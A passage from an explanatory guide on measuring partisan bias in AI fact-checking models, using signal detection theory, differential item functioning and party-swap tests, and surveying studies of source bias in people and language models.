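The rules should also cover which sources count, whether a misleading omission makes a statement false, and where to divide true from false on a scale with a middle rating of Half True. Each side's reviewers then label the claims separately, with the speaker's name removed where possible, and any claim they still can't agree on goes into the disputed group. Even careful reviewers will disagree on some claims. When the four researchers on Markowitz's team checked ten statements without consulting fact-checkers, they were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher found the evidence too ambiguous to call the statement false.

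Such a review is too expensive for thousands of claims, but it can measure the errors in cheaper labels. With the biased labels from the opening example, reviewers who recheck a random 100 of the 460 Party B claims labelled false should overturn about 13. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the evaluator would estimate that 30 to 90 of the 460 labels are wrong. The reviewers should also recheck the claims labelled true, and do the same for Party A. They shouldn't see the model's verdicts until they finish, or each side will know which labels help its case.

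## Separating skill at telling true from false from a lean toward one party

A model that wrongly labels many of Party B's true claims false may be poor at telling that party's true claims from its false ones, or it may have too low a threshold for calling them false. A buyer needs to know which, because better sources could fix the first problem without fixing the second. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint signals in noise, measures the two separately.

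### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose every claim gives a judge some amount of evidence that it is false. False claims give more on average, but the amounts overlap, so some true claims seem more likely to be false than some false ones do. The usual version of the theory assumes that the amounts for true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width. The judge picks a cut-off and labels every claim above it false.

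*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures skill as the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. It is positive when a judge is reluctant to flag and negative when a judge is quick to flag.

An evaluator can calculate both from the false positive rate and the *hit rate*, which is the share of false claims flagged (100% minus the miss rate):

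- **d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)**
- **c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]**

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(10%) = −1.28. The even-handed model flags 80% of each party's false claims and 10% of the true ones. For both parties, its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and its c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

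The table compares this model with two others that also flag 24% of Party A's claims and 38% of Party B's. For those two, both parties have a base rate of 20%, so the whole gap in flag rates comes from the models.

| | Hit rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, all three models | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Party B, even-handed model | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Party B, unequal-treatment model | 80% | 27.5% | 1.44 | −0.12 |
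| Party B, pure-lean model | 92% | 24% | 2.12 | −0.37 |

The unequal-treatment model from the opening examples flags Party B's claims more readily and is worse at telling which of them are false. The pure-lean model is equally skilled with both parties, and only its cut-off has shifted. That shift raises the number of Party B's 200 false claims it catches from 160 to 185, so its vendor could truthfully advertise that it finds more falsehoods.

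It is easy to mistake a change in criterion for a change in skill. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues give an example from police lineups in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. Witnesses who saw the people in a lineup one at a time picked out fewer innocent ones, and some researchers concluded that this method was better. Later analyses found that the witnesses had become more cautious, not more accurate. Similarly, when a vendor announces that an update has halved a model's false positive rate, the update may only have raised the threshold for a positive result.

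The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating the rates. Detecting a small difference in c also takes many claims. With 1,000 claims per party, as here, the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.15.

### When a different cut-off is not prejudice

A lower c for Party B looks like ideological bias, but the best cut-off depends on how common false claims are and on how much harm each kind of error does. A judge should flag a claim when the expected harm of missing a falsehood exceeds the expected harm of a wrong flag. With two bell curves of equal width, this gives:

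**best c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong flag / cost of a miss)] / d′**

where p is the base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the two errors are equally costly. For Party A, with a base rate of 20%, the best c is ln(4)/2.12 = 0.65. For Party B, with 40%, it is ln(1.5)/2.12 = 0.19. A model that used these cut-offs would make 103 errors on Party A's claims instead of the even-handed model's 120, and 140 on Party B's, the same as before. It would also wrongly flag 10.5% of Party B's true claims and only 4.3% of Party A's.

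This model flags any claim that is more likely false than true, whichever party made it. Its c differs between the parties because c reflects only the evidence in the claim, while the probability of falsehood also depends on the party's record. Honest members of Party B are again at a disadvantage because of their colleagues' falsehoods.

If the cost ratio is the same for both parties, it cancels out, and the difference between their best criteria is the logarithm of the odds ratio divided by d′, here ln(2.67)/2.12 = 0.46. An evaluator can treat this as the largest gap that base rates could justify. If a model's c is 0.8 lower for Party B, the party's record can't fully explain the lean. In the pure-lean model the gap is 0.59 and the base rates are equal, so they justify none of it.

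The harm from an error might also depend on the speaker. An agency could reasonably decide that a minister's falsehood does more harm than a backbencher's, and accept more wrong flags on ministers to catch it. But that reason concerns office rather than party, so the gap between the parties should reverse when the other party takes power.

### What the method finds in people

Psychologists have used d′ and c to argue about why people believe false news. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed about 3,400 people true and false headlines, some favouring Democrats and others favouring Republicans, and asked how accurate each was. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Pennycook and Rand concluded that lazy thinking explains belief in fake news better than partisanship does.

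Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the same data, calculating d′ and c twice for each person, once for headlines that suited the person's politics and once for headlines that didn't. Whether a headline suited them explained about 4% of the variation in c but only 1% in d′. Test scores explained 2.6% of the variation in d′ and had no detectable effect on the partisan gap in c. So people who reflect more were better at telling true headlines from false, but they leaned towards their own side just as much.

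These effects are small by the usual conventions, although the partisan shift in c was close to medium in one of the two studies, at 8.8%. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found a similar pattern in another experiment. A headline's fit with people's politics shifted their readiness to call it true by 0.21 (interval 0.16 to 0.26) but had no clear effect on their ability to tell true from false.

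Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023) separated skill at telling true from false from partisan lean in four preregistered experiments with 2,423 participants, reported in *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*. According to a summary by the psychology news site PsyPost, they attribute the partisan gap to overconfidence, meaning that people don't recognise the limits of what they know. In the last experiment, participants who had to judge a headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it passed on fewer false headlines, and the improvement was larger for headlines that supported their own politics.

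A more recent review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), separates a person's overall threshold from how much that threshold shifts between parties. The same split is useful for models. The pure-lean model's c averages −0.07 across the parties and differs by 0.59 between them. Its vendor could make it stricter or more lenient overall by moving both cut-offs by the same amount, and that difference would stay the same.

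### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

Panels with members from both parties give fair labels only if the two sides' errors are about the same size. The largest body of evidence on this is *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined 51 experiments involving 18,815 Americans. Each experiment showed people nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. In one of the oldest, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies that differed only in whether their results showed that executions deter murder. Another described the same welfare policy as backed by either Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

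Ditto and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives both rated information more favourably when it suited them. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The difference between the two groups within each experiment averaged 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.038.

Individual studies vary widely around that average. The true difference in bias in any single study is estimated to fall between −0.175 and 0.175, so either side could be noticeably more biased on a given set of materials. On gun control, for example, one sample gave 0.27 for liberals and −0.25 for conservatives, meaning that the conservatives favoured information against their own side. Another sample gave 0.33 for liberals and 0.54 for conservatives. A balanced panel may therefore be fair across many topics but still favour one side on the topic being tested.

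Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion, arguing that the experimenters had chosen their topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that avoided differences between liberals and conservatives. An experimenter who wants to show that partisanship distorts judgment will look for an issue that both sides care about equally. If one side is more biased across politics as a whole, experiments on such issues could fail to show it. They also objected that it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy, and that judging new information by one's prior beliefs can be rational.

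Ditto's team answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that most of the experimenters weren't comparing liberals with conservatives, so they had little reason to favour either result. The range of topics was also fairly broad, including abortion, immigration, taxes, health care and global warming. A fair comparison has to give both sides the same motive and opportunity to show bias. Two groups can care equally about an issue and still differ in how far they let that affect their judgment.

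That last point is a good defence of using the experiments to measure how people process information, but it doesn't show how often each side is wrong in daily life, where the issues don't come in matched pairs. Ditto's reply largely accepts this limit. It separates bias, which concerns how people reach a belief, from accuracy, or whether the belief is right. Two groups could weigh evidence in the same way and still differ in accuracy because one group's news sources are worse.

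In signal detection terms, these experiments compare how far c, the threshold for judging information true, moves when the information suits someone. They provide little evidence about d′, the ability to tell true from false. The two parties could therefore be equally biased but differ in skill. Batailler and colleagues found a slightly larger partisan shift among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference explained only about half a percent of the variation.

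### How the choice of headlines changes the answer

Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions*, tested people on news they were likely to encounter. They questioned a panel of Americans twelve times over six months about high-profile stories and combined the answers with data on social media engagement. Conservatives were worse at distinguishing truths from falsehoods, partly because the most widely shared falsehoods tended to favour conservatives, while widely shared truths usually favoured liberals.

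An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a liberal and a conservative are equally skilled, with a d′ of 2 for each kind of claim, and equally biased, with a c of 0.5 for claims that suit them and −0.5 for claims that don't. A neutral judge has the same skill and a c of 0 for all claims. In a balanced set of claims, half of the true claims and half of the false ones favour each side. In a lopsided set, 80% of the false claims favour conservatives and 80% of the true ones favour liberals.

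| Judge | Balanced set: false claims flagged | Balanced set: true claims flagged | Balanced set: d′ | Lopsided set: false claims flagged | Lopsided set: true claims flagged | Lopsided set: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 81% | 19% | 1.77 | 74% | 26% | 1.29 |
| Liberal | 81% | 19% | 1.77 | 88% | 12% | 2.40 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2.00 | 84% | 16% | 2.00 |

On the lopsided set, the liberal looks almost twice as skilled as the conservative and beats the neutral judge. The same left-wing lean would put a language model at the top of a ranking based on this set. To avoid this, an evaluator should calculate d′ and c separately for claims that favour each party. All three judges then have a d′ of 2, and the lean appears in c.

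Garrett and Bond found that the material explained only part of conservatives' lower sensitivity, so the example doesn't explain the whole gap. They also found that liberals' sensitivity improved more than conservatives' as the share of partisan news rose.

In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) tried to sample all political news, not just the stories that spread furthest. The study drew 40 items at random from 775,282 Google News articles and 40 from 710 items checked by Snopes, PolitiFact and Truth or Fiction, excluding opinion pieces and anything not about politics. Of these, 49 were true and 31 false. When 1,393 Americans judged them, conservatives were again less able to tell true from false, but liberals were more inclined than conservatives were to believe news that suited them. Both differences were modest.

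The two studies agree about skill, but the finding on bias is contrary to the usual expectation that conservatives are the more biased side. Which news stories to use depends on the purpose. Widely shared stories suit an evaluation of a model that will answer questions about viral posts, while a random sample of articles suits one that will read the daily news.

Clemm von Hohenberg also tested how much the results depend on the choice of headlines. The larger of Pennycook and Rand's two studies used 24 headlines, balanced by truth and by party, and found that Hillary Clinton's supporters were better than Donald Trump's at telling true headlines from false ones. Clemm von Hohenberg redid the analysis 500 times, each time dropping eight headlines at random while keeping the balance. Clinton's supporters did significantly better in only 49.2% of the runs. Noise probably explains some of that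 drop, since each person's score then rests on 16 judgments instead of 24. Even so, a result that holds in only half of such selections is weak evidence for a general claim about the two parties.

The realistic sample also has a weakness. Every Google News item turned out to be true, so all 31 falsehoods came from the fact-checkers. In PsyPost's *Liberals are more truth discerning than conservatives* (2023), Clemm von Hohenberg acknowledged that fact-checkers are probably biased in what they select. If they prefer falsehoods that appeal to conservatives, the sample will resemble the lopsided set above. And because most of the true items came from a different source, people may have told some true items from false ones by style or subject.

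### Differential item functioning

Educational testers often have to decide whether a question is unfair or one group of pupils knows less. A difference in scores alone doesn't show which, because one school may have taught the subject better, so testers compare pupils with the same total score. If pupils from two schools score 70% on a mathematics test, but those from an inland school do much worse on one question about tides, the question may be testing knowledge of the sea. Testers call this *differential item functioning*.

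The method also applies to the people who label claims. If Democratic and Republican labellers each matched the reference labels on 80% to 90% of all claims, but 90% of the Democrats and 50% of the Republicans matched the label on one claim about voter fraud, someone should reread that claim. The label may be wrong, or the wording may mean different things to the two groups. The Republicans may also be mistaken about this one subject, so the gap alone doesn't show that the label or wording is at fault.

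#### Applying it to a model

An evaluator can test a model by treating claims as the pupils and the model as the test question. A true claim passes if the model doesn't flag it. The evaluator matches true claims from the two parties by how many other models wrongly flagged them, then checks whether the model being tested flags the matched claims from both parties equally often.

Suppose ten other models have judged the 800 true claims from Party A and the 600 from Party B. A claim is easy if at most one of them wrongly flagged it, and hard otherwise. The table shows how many true claims each of two new models wrongly flags.

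| True claims | Model X: Party A | Model X: Party B | Model Y: Party A | Model Y: Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 of 640 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 40 of 640 (6%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Hard | 48 of 160 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 160 (38%) | 63 of 300 (21%) |
| All | 80 of 800 (10%) | 105 of 600 (17.5%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |

Model X's overall false positive rate differs clearly between the parties, but not among claims of equal difficulty. The whole difference arises because half of Party B's true claims are hard, compared with a fifth of Party A's. Model Y has the same overall rate for both parties, yet it is more lenient towards Party B on both easy and hard claims.

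The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, a standard statistic for this purpose, combines the rows into one figure. For each level of difficulty, with N claims in total, the evaluator calculates two products and then adds each up across the levels:

**odds ratio = sum of (B flagged × A unflagged / N) ÷ sum of (B unflagged × A flagged / N)**

A value of 1 means equal treatment of matched claims, and Model X gets exactly 1. For Model Y, the top sum is 12 × 600/940 + 63 × 100/460 = 21.4 and the bottom sum is 288 × 40/940 + 237 × 60/460 = 43.2, for a ratio of 0.49. At equal difficulty, Model Y's odds of a wrong flag are about half as high for Party B.

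The evaluator should repeat the comparison for false claims and never mix them with the true ones, because mixing them can make a perfect model appear biased against Party B. Among claims that five of ten imperfect models flagged, a larger share of Party B's will be false, because its base rate of false claims is higher. A perfect model would flag exactly the false claims, and so would flag a larger share of Party B's.

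#### A bias in every item

The method compares each item with the rest, so it can't detect a bias that all the items share. If every question on a school test penalised inland pupils equally, their total scores would fall. The testers would then match them with less able coastal pupils, and no question would look biased.

The same problem could reverse how we read the table. Party B's claims may be hard because they are vague or technical, or they may count as hard only because all ten other models are biased against Party B and wrongly flag its claims more often. In the second case, Model X passes because it shares their bias, and Model Y, which wrongly flags 12.5% of each party's true claims, could be the fair one.

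An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty with something other than the models' verdicts. For claims about unemployment, the evaluator could match the two parties' claims on the size of the change, how long ago it happened and the size of the state. If all the models still wrongly flag Party B's true claims more often after matching, difficulty of this kind isn't the reason.

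## Changing the party while keeping the claim

A *swap test* shows the judge the same claim under each party's name, whereas matching can only pair claims that are similar. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. It is harder to tell whether the difference was justified, because a speaker's record can be real evidence about a claim.

### Running the test

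Suppose the claim is "Unemployment in the state fell by two points between 2018 and 2022." The evaluator asks the model how likely this is to be false, once with a Party A state senator as the speaker, once with a Party B state senator and once with no speaker. Both senators should be invented, so that the model can react only to their party. The version without a speaker helps show whether a gap between the other two answers comes from extra doubt about one party or extra trust in the other.

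The evaluator should send each version in a separate request. In an exploratory audit in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), chat models usually rated one argument under several names within a single conversation, so a rating could depend on the names that came before. The evaluator should also send the requests in random order, so that a model update halfway through doesn't affect one party more than the other. If the prompt includes answer options, their order and labels should vary too. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found that both changed the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and that telling the models the order was random didn't help.

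Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, happened to send the same true-or-false questions to three Claude models twice, and the two runs agreed on 96–97% of verdicts. If swapping the party changes 3% of such a model's verdicts, that rate alone is not evidence of bias, because repeating the same prompts could change as many. The evaluator needs to check whether the changes mostly go against one party.

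Say a model judges 500 claims under both names. It flags 30 of them only when the speaker is from Party B and 10 only when the speaker is from Party A, and it gives the other 460 the same verdict both times. The effect is (30 − 10)/500, or 4 percentage points against Party B. With b and a for the two counts and n for the number of claims:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √[(b + a) − (b − a)²/n] / n**

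This gives a margin of 2.5 points, so the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5. If the evaluator had used 500 different claims for each party, with flag rates of 20% and 24%, the margin would have been about 5 points and the result inconclusive. Running each claim several times and averaging the results reduces the model's random noise, but it can't make up for too few claims.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. AlDahoul and Zaki gave their invented posters irrelevant details, such as a star sign and a favourite colour. If the party changes verdicts no more than the star sign does, there is no party effect to explain. They also included a *positive control*, a poster with two earlier posts rated false. Any model that uses the account information should treat that poster's claims as less credible. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so when they rated claims from 0 to 100,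 but their one-word verdicts barely changed. A party test that collected only one-word verdicts from these models could therefore miss a real effect.

The wording of a label can affect a model's answer as much as the label itself. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed the same view to different holders. GPT-4o committed to a moral judgment 80.6% of the time when the prompt began with "Note that" and called the view "your" own, compared with 24.2% when it used "your" alone. Such effects were much smaller in five newer models, but trying several wordings is still worthwhile.

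### Swapping the speaker and mirroring the content

A *mirrored claim* makes the same statement about someone from the other party, as in "taxes rose under Governor X" and "taxes rose under Governor Y". AI companies use mirrored prompts for the neutrality scores they publish. But when the claims are factual, one can be true and the other false. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 such pairs, and taxes rose under 60 of the Party A governors and 40 of the Party B governors. A perfect judge would mark 40 of the claims about Party A and 60 of those about Party B as false, a 20-point gap that comes entirely from the governors' records.

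Even when both claims are true, one may be easier to doubt. A tax rise of 0.1%, for example, is easier to dispute than one of 5%. Researchers therefore need to match mirrored claims against an official record, as in the unemployment test described earlier. They can also use only false claims. *Is the Political Right More Credulous?* (2020) did this in an experiment with a representative sample of Americans, who judged false and damaging claims about their political opponents. It found no evidence that people on the right were especially likely to believe them. But one false claim can still sound more plausible than another.

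*PolBiX*, by Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, replaces neutral terms in German claims with euphemisms or harsher equivalents, keeping the facts fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes. An English version might compare "the estate tax raised more money last year" with "the death tax raised more money last year". This method can detect a reaction to slogans, which changing the speaker would miss.

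Changing the speaker can also accidentally change the claim. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, each with four different party labels and once without a label. The models classified each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The label of the Greens made "positive" 13.9 points more likely, and the label of the far-right FPÖ made "negative" 17.2 points more likely. The labels of the two centrist parties also affected the models, although they had no effect on human coders in the original experiment.

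One of the statements was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Adding a party's name after "We" changes the promise, since the Greens and the FPÖ would presumably mean different policies by "modern". Some of the shift may therefore come from reading the statement correctly. For a fact-checking test, the evaluator should drop claims that contain "I", "we" or "my opponent", as AlDahoul and Zaki did with first-person claims.

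Vallejo Vera and Driggers' results also show why a plain effect size is best. In a regression that adjusts for each statement, the Greens' label raises the chance of "positive" by 45.6 points instead of 13.9, probably because the larger figure describes a borderline statement rather than the average one. The share of statements whose code changed in each direction would have been easier to interpret.

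### When the party is evidence

Even a perfectly calibrated judge can change its answer when the party changes. The party-average judge described earlier, which knows only the speaker's party, answers 20% for Party A and 40% for Party B. Once a judge has evidence about the claim itself, Bayes' rule combines it with the party's record:

**odds that the claim is false = odds from the party's record × strength of the evidence**

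The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Suppose the evidence is an official table that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true, which gives a strength of 1/50. The odds that the claim is false then fall from 0.25 to 0.005 for Party A, a probability of 0.5%, and from 0.67 to 0.013 for Party B, a probability of 1.3%.

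| Evidence about the claim | Party A: chance it is false | Party B: chance it is false | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Favours truth by 5 to 1 | 4.8% | 11.8% | 7.0 |
| Favours truth by 50 to 1 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.8 |
| Favours falsehood by 50 to 1 | 92.6% | 97.1% | 4.5 |

A fair judge could therefore show a 20-point gap on the bare claim, but not when the prompt includes the official table. The evaluator should run the swap test with and without the table and check whether adding it shrinks the gap, as it would for a fair judge.

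The odds allow a stricter check. In every row, Party B's odds are 2.67 times Party A's, which is the most that these records can justify. Suppose a model with the table in front of it answers 2% for Party A and 10% for Party B. Both numbers look reassuringly low, but the odds are 0.020 and 0.111, a ratio of 5.4. The party's name is doing about twice the work that its record supports. (Small probabilities make this ratio unstable, so the evaluator should average the logarithm of the odds over many claims.)

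People do seem to rely less on party as they learn more, at least when forming opinions. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments on how far a party's position sways people's views of a policy. Information about the policy reduced the party's influence, but thinking harder did not. Asking a model to "think carefully" about a claim may likewise be a poor substitute for giving it the figures.

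Suitable accuracy records are hard to find. Figures from a fact-checker's archive depend on which claims the fact-checker chose to check, and a party's overall record may not apply to the claim at hand. Party B could be wrong in 40% of its claims overall but no more often than Party A when quoting unemployment rates. In that case, the record would not justify judging a claim about unemployment rates differently depending on which party made it.

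People's impressions of politicians' accuracy are no substitute for a record of it. Klunin and Sloboda, in *We Dislike Them, so They Lie*, asked 122 Slovaks about the accuracy of politicians whom the fact-checker Demagog.SK had also assessed. On average, respondents overestimated how often politicians made false claims, compared with Demagog's data, and the overestimate was larger for politicians they disliked. If Demagog prefers to check claims that look false, as PolitiFact does, the real overestimate was even larger. A model trained on what people write about politicians could pick up the same exaggeration.

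### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists have argued over this in studies of people. Many of the experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined vary either a study's conclusion, as in the death penalty experiment, or the party behind a policy, as in the welfare experiment. Researchers then interpret any difference in people's ratings as *motivated reasoning*, which means reasoning towards the answer they want.

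In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object that both designs change more than the motive. Changing the conclusion or the party also changes how well the information fits what the person already believes, and those beliefs can affect judgment even when the person has no wish to reach a particular answer.

For example, take someone who is 80% sure that executions don't deter murder. Sound studies reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, unsound ones reach it half the time, and the person thinks a new study is equally likely to be either. By this person's estimate, a sound study has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of finding no deterrence, and an unsound one has a 50% chance. If the study finds no deterrence, the person should then be 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50) = 60% sure that it is sound. If it finds deterrence,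 the same calculation gives 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50) = 34%. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can therefore rate identical methods very differently depending on the result.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) uses an experiment that removes this explanation. Participants answered factual questions with a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the US murder rate for 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants then received a message that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated how likely it was to have come from True News.

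A participant who follows Bayes' rule and has just called both directions equally likely should learn nothing about the source from either message. Their starting belief can't explain a difference, because the number already reflects it. Yet participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that went against it, with a standard error of 0.6. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and again in a replication a year later. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the US, fell between the two.

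Another possible explanation is that the message makes people think again about the question, which moves them towards their party's answer. Thaler found no sign that people thought more about one kind of message, since they spent 14.6 seconds on those that suited their party and 14.8 on the others. So the objection by Tappin and colleagues weakens the older experiments, but some motivated reasoning still appears in a design that addresses it.

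An evaluator could adapt Thaler's design for a language model. The model first estimates the unemployment rate at the end of a governor's term, choosing a figure it considers equally likely to be too high or too low. In a separate request, the evaluator repeats that figure, says that a source which is either always right or always wrong puts the true rate higher, and asks how likely the source is to be right. Another request is the same except that the source puts the rate lower. If the model consistently gives more trust to the message that favors one party, the parties' records can't justify the difference. The method works only if the first figure really is the model's midpoint, which the evaluator can check by asking the model how likely the true rate is to be above it.

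### What happens when models see the source

The best-known swap experiment on language models concerns nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The conditions included no source, "a person" and "a person from China". Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered average agreement in all four models, and most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and under 3 for o3-mini.

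The models' written explanations suggest that hostility to China isn't the main cause. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 likewise rated a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judge a statement by the views they expect its source to hold.

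A release about the study on the science news service idw advises people to ask a model the same question with and without a source, and says that if the results change "you've likely hit a bias". For judgments of truth, that conclusion is premature, because a fair judge may also change its answer when evidence is thin. But a fall from 95% to zero is far too large for any source's record of accuracy to explain. The models were also rating agreement rather than truth, and a model can be inconsistent about what it agrees with and still judge facts evenly.

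Loi tested the idea of expected views with politically opposed sources, pairing each source with arguments on both sides of an issue. On US policy towards AI, GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 out of 1 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it came from the College Republicans. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 from CODEPINK and 0.72 from the College Republicans. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores by about the same amount. An evaluator would have reported a large bias against the left after testing only the national-security argument, and almost none after testing only the civil-rights argument.

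A party swap therefore needs claims that suit each side. Loi doesn't establish that a mismatch between source and argument caused the gap, since the two groups also differ in expertise and familiarity. In the earlier audit, a mismatch could even raise an argument's rating. Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the speaker was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. In another conversation, a mismatch had the opposite effect, and the model lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the speaker was a leader of the centre-left SPD.

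AlDahoul and Zaki's study is closer to fact-checking, because its models judged whether claims from PolitiFact's archive were true. It compared models before and after *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions. The main result was that one openly published post-training method made models slightly less likely, by under a percentage point, to judge a claim true when the poster had a lower-status job. None of the seven commercial models tested in October 2026 showed this effect.

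A secondary analysis used 552 politically neutral claims from posters who called themselves a "Proud Democrat", a "Proud Republican" or neither. Post-training shifted Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B towards doubting Republicans more, relative to Democrats, and shifted OLMo-2 32B the other way. Near a probability of 50%, the shifts were about 0.8, 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points respectively. Llama and Tülu-3 start from the same raw model, while Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 share much of their post-training. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the raw model, although three models are weak evidence for this.

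These figures describe changes during training, so they don't show that any finished model doubts one party more. Earlier in the project, training had changed a model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji about as much as the two smaller shifts. Three model families also judged claims from self-declared Democrats false less often than claims with no party label. AlDahoul and Zaki suggest that the models may be reacting to someone openly stating a party, whichever it is. Adding a "proud independent" poster would help check this. AlDahoul and Zaki didn't test the commercial models for party effects.

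### Should a fact-checker use the speaker's identity?

Loi argues that a model's judgment of a claim should sometimes change when the speaker's party changes. A judge should ignore the source when it can inspect the evidence directly, as with a mathematical proof. But most claims reach a model as testimony, so hiding the speaker removes useful information about who is speaking and what they stand to lose. For example, a politician who admits that unemployment rose under their own party's governor is probably more believable than an opponent who says the same thing.

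The party alone improves predictions only slightly. Across both parties, the party-average judge gets a Brier score of 0.20, about 5% better than the 0.21 for a judge that rates every claim 30% likely to be false. Neither judge would flag any claim at a threshold of 50%.

The party makes the most difference when weak evidence leaves a claim near the threshold. Suppose the evidence favours falsehood by 2 to 1. A judge that uses the parties' records puts the chance that the claim is false at 33% if it comes from Party A and 57% if it comes from Party B, so it flags the claim only when it comes from Party B. A judge that ignores party puts the chance at 46% in either case and doesn't flag the claim. Among 100 such claims from Party B, 57 are false, so using the party gets 57 verdicts right instead of 43. But it also flags 43 true claims that it would not have flagged, on the same evidence, if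 they had come from Party A.

The case against using a speaker's party to judge a claim is that it penalizes honest speakers for their colleagues' false claims, which is also the complaint about profile evidence. AlDahoul and Zaki describe doubting a claim because of who makes it as a form of "testimonial injustice", a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Using the party can also compound the judge's errors. If the party's record is made up of the judge's own flags, each wrong flag on Party B raises the base rate that the judge will use against that party's next claim.

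For published verdicts, the case for ignoring the speaker's party seems stronger. Using the party helps most when evidence is weak, and a careful fact-checker can then say that there isn't enough evidence for a verdict. When the evidence is strong, ignoring the party loses almost no accuracy. A checker who ignores the party can still consider facts about the individual, such as whether the speaker saw the event or has repeated a claim after a correction. A rule against using the party also makes swap tests easier to interpret, because any consistent party effect then breaks the rule, regardless of the parties' records of accuracy.

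Telling a model to ignore the source may not be enough. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names. Several models strongly and consistently preferred particular outlets, and instructions to ignore the outlet did little to change this. Removing the source's name before the model sees the claim is safer.

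### How swap tests fail

Removing a speaker's name doesn't always hide their party. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, 190,491 tweets by members of Congress with the authors' names removed. When asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Its internal activity contained much more information about party than its answers did. A simple classifier trained on that activity gave a Republican's tweet a more Republican score than a Democrat's in 94.5% of random pairs.

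If a model has inferred the party from the wording, the version with no speaker isn't neutral, and adding the correct party will change little. The swap test will then understate how much party matters. Using plain claims about neutral subjects reduces this problem. For claims in politicians' own words, the evaluator can first prompt the model to guess the party, then report results separately for the claims where it guesses well.

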